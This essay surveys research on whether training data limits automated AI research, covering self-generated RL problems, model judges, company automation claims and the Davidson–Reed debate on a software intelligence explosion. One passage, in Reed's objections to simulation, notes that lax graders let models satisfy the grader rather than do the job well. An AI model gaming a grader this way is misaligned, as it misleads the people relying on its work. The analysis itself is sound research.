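The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875 and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the model can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. Builders of RL environments also look for tasks that models can only occasionally solve, but they have to adjust the difficulty themselves as models improve.

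The models practised only on code, but their maths improved too. The average maths score rose by 10.9 percentage points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for one specialised in code. Across maths and coding, models trained this way beat earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems by 1.8 points. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters respectively.

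As with R1-Zero, "zero data" refers only to post-training, because the base models had already learned from human text and code. Running a program in Python shows only what that program does, so inventing more problems this way wouldn't fill gaps in coverage such as a tax office's unwritten rules.

People supplied something essential in each of these projects.

| Project | Work done by models | What people supplied |
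|---|---|---|
| *AutoData* | Writing and improving selection programs | A curated dataset, the features to choose from and the tests |
| *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* | Choosing or rewriting examples | The pool of examples, the training recipe, the tests and, for the best result, a research procedure |
| *SWE-smith* | Installing software, adding bugs and writing reports | Working software with tests, checks on installation and the final benchmark |
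| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | Filtering changes, building environments and writing tests and instructions | The repositories and the original code changes |
| *Absolute Zero* | Inventing and solving problems | The base model's training data, the types of problem, the Python checker and the final tests |

### Building an office for a model to work in

A public code repository is nearly a finished environment. Most other kinds of work have no equivalent that an agent can download. Barber and Denain heard that model-written copies of websites are often too buggy to use.

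Mercor bought the environment company Deeptune in 2026. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, but he doesn't say how much of that work models did. He also argues that an agent needs to know how a particular company does a task, as well as how people do it in general. An agent could learn some of this by itself from the company's systems, but someone would have to give it access and tell it when the result was wrong.

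When the subject is well known, graders for such work are easier to automate than the environments. In *Compute as Teacher*, for example, a model wrote the medical rubrics. Nobody has shown that this also holds for a company's unwritten rules.

### Judging answers and checking workers

Researchers usually measure a model judge by how often it agrees with people. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,699 coding tasks that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. On tasks it hadn't seen, it gave the same label as people 75.3% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about as often, but they were ranking answers rather than labelling difficulty, so the two figures don't show that the model judges difficulty as well as a person.

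Accuracy at this level is good enough for sorting a large collection of tasks, but not for grading attempts at difficult ones. If a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts, and a judge is right about 75% of both good and bad attempts, about 94% of the attempts it rewards will be failures. Progress in automating software tasks, where a program can check the work by running the code, may therefore not carry over to advice or management.

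Asking a model to judge the content of web pages barely improved data filtering in AutoData. Gemini 3 Flash counted the false claims, reasoning steps and faulty steps in each page. The best filter using those counts gave a prediction error of 0.9502, compared with 0.9504 for a filter that used only how predictable the text was. Truthful pages may still be better training data in ways that don't show up in the small model used in the test.

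Checking other workers is the least tested job. Mechanize's staff doubt that models can do it reliably, and there seems to be no public measurement of how often a model notices that a contractor's task is broken or was written by a chatbot. Kang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to label what other agents did in each attempt, including whether an idea was new or shallow, so the 27% and 67% above also depend on a model's assessment. They acknowledge that these labels involve judgment.

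### What companies say about their own work

Foody claimed in a November 2026 post that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, or running AI models, as on employee salaries. The post doesn't give the amounts or the company's spending on the contracted experts who produce the data. Mercor reportedly paid those experts more than $4 million a day in August. Payments at that rate would leave at most $4.2 million a day for everything else, even at October's rate of revenue. If inference costs three times as much as salaries, Mercor could spend no more than about $3.2 million a day on it without making a loss.

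So Mercor probably still spends more on human experts than on models, unless it is losing money or pays the $4 million only on working days. Foody says the inference spending makes employees better at their jobs, but he doesn't say it replaces experts.

Anthropic publishes a broader measure of automation, which it calls its R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The index covers research and development as a whole, so the share for data work could be much higher or lower.

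OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Cleaning a dataset or comparing two filters would fit the definition, but the milestone isn't specific to data. OpenAI has described data work only anecdotally, telling NBC in February that a researcher might use its Codex agent to monitor a training run or "clean up a data set".

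## Arguments over whether data would limit automated AI research

If AI systems took over AI research, they would have to find or make the good material and reliable checks that people supplied in the tests above. Researchers disagree about how much this would slow them down. In Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, senior research fellow Tom Davidson expects only a fairly minor delay once AI systems can do the research. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies can't get most of the data they need without deploying their models throughout the economy, which would be slow and expensive. Neither essay reports an experiment, so most of the evidence for and against their claims has to come from elsewhere.

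### Three stages of automation

Davidson separates three stages, which he expects to overlap. In the first, developers improve AI systems until the systems can do AI research as well as people can. The second is a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while computing power stays roughly the same. In the third, AI systems learn the rest of the economy's work, from bookkeeping to running a factory.

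Davidson defines the second stage as starting when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. A real company would use both, and he guesses that this would give it ten times as much research effort as people alone. If effort and compute contribute equally to progress, software would then improve about three times as fast (√10). He estimates that AI progress as a whole would be roughly twice as fast. On these very rough numbers, the explosion begins while people are still useful and can still write data for the models.

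The kind of data that might be missing differs by stage. In the first stage, a company needs examples of good AI research. In the second, it needs examples better than any person could give, about techniques no person has used. In the third, it needs examples of almost every other job.

### Learning to do AI research

Davidson thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the first stage, although he gives it the least attention. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates research judgement, such as records of why somebody abandoned a promising experiment. The gap would matter little if practice at coding also improved this judgement, but the studies of transfer from RL didn't test whether it does. Without such transfer, a company might have to record its researchers' screens or build RL environments for most parts of their work.

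Transformer, reporting Reed's view, lists many skills that take experience to learn, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects, running huge computing clusters and producing the chips inside them. AI would not need all of these skills for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition requires no new chips, so people could go on making them. Designing experiments and choosing between projects would be harder to leave to people.

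AI developers have one advantage in collecting this data because the research happens inside their own companies. They can see where a model goes wrong, ask a colleague what she would have done, and build a task around the answer without persuading a customer to share data. But some of the data accumulates slowly. If a senior researcher chooses a new direction twice a year and learns six months later whether each choice was good, a company with 200 such researchers would collect 400 examples a year, which is very few given how inefficiently today's models learn.

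One reader of the essay suggested that an explosion might be difficult until AI systems can learn from about as little data as people do, because research judgement has to keep up with a changing field. Davidson answers a similar objection in a footnote. He says people would continue to do the parts of research with little data, and AI systems working alone would get by with constant testing and very long thinking. This would hold the systems back badly in some areas, but their speed and numbers could make up for it. If he is right, AI systems could match human researchers overall while still being worse at learning from few examples, and they would still have that weakness in the second stage.

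### Improving on the best human examples

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Most current methods, such as filtering and paid demonstrations, raise data quality towards that ceiling. Once a model is better than the best experts, copying them no longer helps.

Developers can still make better data, but it takes more work. An expert can set a problem she couldn't solve herself, as long as she can check the answer. A model can also work on a problem for a long time and train on the result, so that the next version finds the answer more quickly. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a program identifies the correct solution, the next model can train on that solution without a person having to write it. The company uses computing power for the 1,000 attempts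 instead of an expert's time.

The ceiling matters because forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, including Davidson's own, extend the past trend in training efficiency. If much of that trend came from better data, as the recipe-and-dataset experiment suggests for small models, some of the gains may have come from approaching the ceiling. Davidson accepts that the forecasts would then be too aggressive.

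He argues that the effect may be small because data has been getting closer to the ceiling for years, and in many areas progress plausibly hasn't slowed. This argument is fair for mathematics and programming, where models have improved quickly by learning from their own checked solutions. But those subjects also have the best graders. Elsewhere, a developer often can't pick out the one superhuman answer in 1,000, so the ceiling could be much harder to pass.

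### New techniques with nothing written about them

The other problem is the lack of training data about new inventions. Today's models understand the Transformer network because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI system invents something equally important, no such material exists. The system could therefore match human researchers on methods covered in its training data but fall behind them on methods it has just invented. Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax".

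An AI system could write a paper on its discovery and add it to the next model's training data, but the model would learn less from the paper than a human reader would. Davidson estimates that today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. The system would therefore probably have to write many varied explanations, worked examples and pieces of code. The experiments on rewriting small collections suggest that this works but has limits, since the gain from rewriting each web page had almost levelled off by 32 versions. The system could do better than those experiments, because it could use the new technique in hundreds of different settings and report results that the original paper didn't contain.

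People have to learn new techniques too. AI systems might eventually be much better at this than people, since thousands of copies could practise at once. Until then, a company could avoid the need to learn new techniques by using only familiar ones, but that would also slow progress by ruling out promising ideas.

The essay gives two accounts of how long this handicap lasts. In the summary, every new technique arrives without a library, so each step of progress takes longer by about the same proportion. Later, Davidson says the handicap disappears once AI systems have learned to master new concepts efficiently, which would make it a one-time delay. He would be surprised if the ceiling and the missing library together made the whole explosion take more than twice as long, though this is his judgement rather than a calculated result.

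He doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much at this stage, because researchers can reuse the same dataset in every experiment. Each experiment does need its own compute, and he considers a shortage of compute a more serious threat to the explosion.

### Costs that grow shorter and waits that don't

Davidson's central claim is that a handicap of the same size at every step slows progress without stopping it from accelerating. The arithmetic supports him, provided that the handicap is proportional. Suppose progress comes in equal steps, the first step takes six months, and each later step takes 70% as long as the one before. The total time for all the steps is

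*total = first step ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 months*

If every step takes 50% longer, the first takes nine months and the total is 30 months. Suppose instead that each step needs an extra three months to collect real-world data, and that nothing can shorten this wait.

| | No handicap | Every step 50% longer | Three extra months per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6.0 months | 9.0 months | 9.0 months |
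| Step 2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Step 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Step 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| First ten steps | 19.4 | 29.2 | 49.4 |
| All steps | 20 | 30 | No limit |

Both handicaps add three months to the first step, so an observer couldn't tell them apart at the start. By the tenth step, the fixed wait still adds three months, while the other handicap adds only about four days. With the fixed wait, progress speeds up for a while and then settles at just under four steps a year.

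Progress could accelerate even if a proportional handicap grew over time. If the handicap grew by 10% from each step to the next, each step would take 77% as long as the last. It would have to grow by about 43% a step to prevent acceleration.

For AI research itself, the evidence favours the proportional handicap. The agents in AutoData got a result from a small trained model in about ten minutes, and other agents improved nanochat's training recipe in two days. Training a leading model takes far longer, but the delay comes from compute, and more efficient training could shorten it. There is no obvious reason each software advance should need three months of new data from outside the company. A fixed wait is much more plausible in the third stage, where a model may need data on whether a patient recovered or how a company's annual accounts turned out.

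Even there, waiting for data slows acceleration only if people can't collect it in advance. A company that started recording factory work two years early wouldn't have to wait for those recordings later. Progress could also keep accelerating with four batches of data a year if each batch supported a bigger advance than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models these effects mathematically, with separate terms for the strength of the feedback, the growing difficulty of further improvement, and the delay before a better model makes research more productive.

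### How strong the feedback is now

The 70% in the illustration is an assumption, and steps of progress might not get shorter at all. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether improvements in AI now speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or human researchers. They multiply three quantities:

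*strength of feedback = return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency*

The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. Based on past models, they calculate that multiplying training efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Progress accelerates by itself if the return to research, multiplied by these 6.5 points and by the gain in research productivity per point, is greater than 1. Each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

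Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain in research productivity has been 9% per point since coding agents launched, which makes the product about 0.6. A method that doubles training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which at that rate makes research about 1.5 times as productive. Research would have to become about twice as productive for the acceleration to sustain itself, so they conclude that the feedback is currently too weak but getting stronger. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are a poor measure of how much it speeds up research as a whole.

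The 15% threshold is also very sensitive to assumptions about the past. The table recalculates it after changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and research effort both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency rises tenfold each year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Research effort rises sixfold each year | 0.6 | 25% |
| Half of the gain in efficiency came from better data, and that half stops | 0.5 | 31% |

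The tenfold rise is Ho's best guess from the section on past progress, and at that figure a 9% gain would be enough. Research effort could also rise faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The last row shows why the human-quality ceiling could matter. If better data supplied half of past progress and AI systems couldn't keep improving the data, they would have to help research about twice as much to compensate. Davidson expects data to keep improving, but more slowly, which would put the threshold between 15% and 31%.

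Cunningham and colleagues include data in their model as a separate input that could weaken the feedback, but they don't estimate by how much. They cite researchers on both sides, including earlier work by Ho's group suggesting that most progress in algorithms lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, the feedback would itself ease a data shortage. They found almost no figures on what AI companies spend on data. In a July note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

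A shortage of compute could prevent a software intelligence explosion before a shortage of data would. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that accounting for limited compute divides the return to research by about three, which puts it below the level needed for progress to accelerate. It proposes experiments to settle the question, including one to isolate how much of past software progress came from data.

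### The case for deployment

An explosion in AI software might bring little improvement in most other skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI systems might become very good at improving algorithms but remain mediocre at most jobs because they lack data.

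Reed argues that a model improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests without becoming much more capable outside it. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Reed starts from the claim that models seem to become good at whatever developers give them a chance to practise, which is why a model can beat law graduates in an exam without being able to work as a lawyer. He cites Mechanize's account of its own work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct a single failure. In April 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly described generalisation as patchy and each further task as more expensive to solve. More recent results on transfer, such as the gains on six outside benchmarks from training on 1,700 coding tasks, are somewhat more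 encouraging.

Correcting failures one at a time needn't be slow if a company can afford enough engineers. If each of 1,000 occupations required 100 of these week-long projects, the total would be 100,000 weeks of work, or about a year for 2,000 engineers, and AI systems might do some of it. The bigger problem is that the engineers might not know what to put in the environments.

Reed answers that for most jobs the necessary data doesn't exist. The internet contains a great deal of writing about work but few records of people doing it. He says that Claude, for example, can write convincing strategy advice for Dominion, a popular board game, but isn't very good at playing it. Programming is the main exception because the code people post online is the work itself. Without the internet, he guesses, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making the data for AI coding. At Mercor's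 average rate of $86 an hour, even ten billion hours would cost $860 billion.

He says a more efficient learner wouldn't help if there is no relevant data. But most jobs have some. Manuals and textbooks don't show every step of an audit, yet a trainee who has read them needs far less time with an experienced auditor than one who hasn't. The missing data is the part of the job that the trainee learns at work.

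Reed has two objections to the next possibility, simulation. First, an AI system can't check whether a simulation is good without access to the real task. Second, he notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. A simulated job that also accepted bad work would teach a model to satisfy the grader rather than do the job well.

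He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. A model could simulate a million shoppers, but their purchases would only reflect the model's existing predictions. Only a real product launch would show what customers preferred. This is a good argument about sales, negotiation and politics, where success depends on other people's choices, but a much weaker one about work such as reconciling accounts, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Human managers don't know their customers' preferences in advance either. They try something and adjust, and an AI system that could learn on the job might do the same.

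Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop such a system, because they would need a varied set of real problems to test which ways of learning work well. He quotes two people with similar views. One is Patel, who has written that a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which models improve by working across the economy, is necessary. In the passage Transformer quotes, Patel suspects that developers will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field". In Patel's version of the argument, the shortage lasts only as long as models need so many examples, whereas Reed thinks that some of the data can't exist before deployment, however well models learn.

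The other is Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world". Reed also credits him with the idea that deploying AI changes the work that remains. If an AI system handles routine insurance claims, for example, employees are left with the unusual ones, and fraudsters start writing claims designed to fool the system. A recording made before the system was deployed would then be out of date.

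### Whether a better way of learning would carry over

Davidson's main reply is that people confuse a trained model with the method that trained it. A model trained to play chess can't play Go, but the training method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero works for both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use that ability to learn string theory. A method that AI systems develop on digital tasks should therefore work on many other tasks.

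Developers could also test this as they went. They might develop a method on coding and maths, then see how quickly it learned a computer game, specialist accounting software or a government's old IT system. If it did well on tasks this different, it would probably do well on a few real jobs too. This partly answers Reed's point about varied problems, since the digital world has many kinds.

However, a learning method that transfers to a new setting can still be slow there. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play against itself very quickly under exact rules. Transformer contrasts this with a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Developers of those cars followed a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took decades because each round on real roads was slow and mistakes were dangerous.

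The outcome also depends on whether AI systems will learn from as few examples as people do. Davidson expects that they will, because the human brain shows it is possible and there are several ways to achieve it. He is unsure whether training a model from scratch will ever be that efficient. He is more hopeful about in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input without changing its parameters, although he thinks the model would need to build internal representations richer than words. Models could also generate practice material from a few real examples.

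No published experiment comes close to what he expects. The largest data saving in Kim and colleagues' work on small datasets was about fivefold, and that was an extrapolation, whereas models train on at least 100,000 times as many tokens as a person encounters. AI systems doing many years' worth of research in one year might close that gap, but the forecast for the third stage depends on a result that the second stage must first produce.

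### Recording people at work

Given an efficient learner, Davidson thinks that collecting the data would be quick. If 1,000 people in one job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience:

*1,000 people × 4 months ÷ 12 = 333 years*

The cost would be high but not prohibitive. At 40 hours a week and $86 an hour, it would be about $60 million per job, or $60 billion for 1,000 jobs. People filmed doing their ordinary work would presumably accept much less, because an employer is already paying them.

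The number of years overstates how much an AI system could learn from the recordings. Each person supplies the same four months, so 1,000 accountants would record at least 1,000 quarterly closes but no full year at one company. With 10,000 people, recording the same 333 years would take only 12 days, and most of the recordings would miss the end of the quarter. Recording more people can make up for a shortage of examples, but it doesn't make the consequences of a decision appear any sooner. Davidson recognises a related limit, that an AI system would have to learn skills specific to one role by following the one person who has them.

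In Transformer, Reed objects that so much knowledge is implicit that recordings couldn't easily capture it. He imagines that every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, explained what they were doing and answered the AI system's questions. Training the system would first require months of recordings, and the initial attempt would fail. Engineers would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data and try again. He thinks these delays would add up to several years.

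Repeated failure could turn data collection into a fixed wait. If the recordings lack something important, nobody may discover this until the model has trained on them and failed, and the next round can't start before then. But three rounds of four months would still take only a year. A delay of several years would require more failures, long gaps between rounds, or results that take months to appear. Reed's estimate is most plausible for complicated physical work like chipmaking and much less so for office jobs, where a model can try a task, get feedback and try again the same day.

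### Whether companies would share their data

Recording 1,000 people also requires their employers' permission, which Davidson considers a bigger uncertainty than the time needed. A company's private knowledge may be its main advantage over competitors, and an AI developer that learned from it could sell the result to all of those competitors. Developers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

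He gives two reasons why this might change. The data could become so valuable that a developer would pay more for it, perhaps in the developer's own shares, than the company expected to earn by keeping it. Or the company and the developer could agree that a model trained on the company's data would work only for that company. Such exclusive deals preserve the company's advantage, but they slow learning because no model is trained on data from a whole industry.

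Davidson uses an invented sandwich industry to show why a high price may not be enough to get companies to sell their data. Three companies supply bread, butter and cheese, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company now controls the scarce ingredient and can claim $4 of that. The other two are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they had before, so no pair wants to sell without the third. If all three are about to sell for $3 each, any one of them could get $4 by holding out. A joint deal might therefore fail even though all three would gain from it.

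Among the other obstacles he lists, companies may not trust the developer to keep its promises, employees may resist training their replacements, and privacy law may cause delays in some industries. But once one firm in a competitive industry uses AI successfully, its rivals will find it hard not to do the same. He guesses that AI systems will learn to do most of the work in such industries within a year of the software explosion. He makes no such forecast for hospitals, government departments and other organizations that face little competition.

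Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more power than they realise and should use it, as he says Ukraine is doing. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise argues that faster model development doesn't remove obstacles to deployment. But companies can't protect all their knowledge by refusing to sell it, since developers already pay former employees to describe how they worked. Former employees can supply the general method more easily than the daily records, which Reed considers essential.

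Deployment could also bring in data without deals, because better models attract more users and earn more money. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, in which growth produces both data and the money for more compute, but they expect it to work more slowly than feedback within AI research. Reed suggests that AI companies may run businesses themselves, one industry at a time, or build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. They would no longer need another company's permission, but would first have to spend time and money building and running the businesses.
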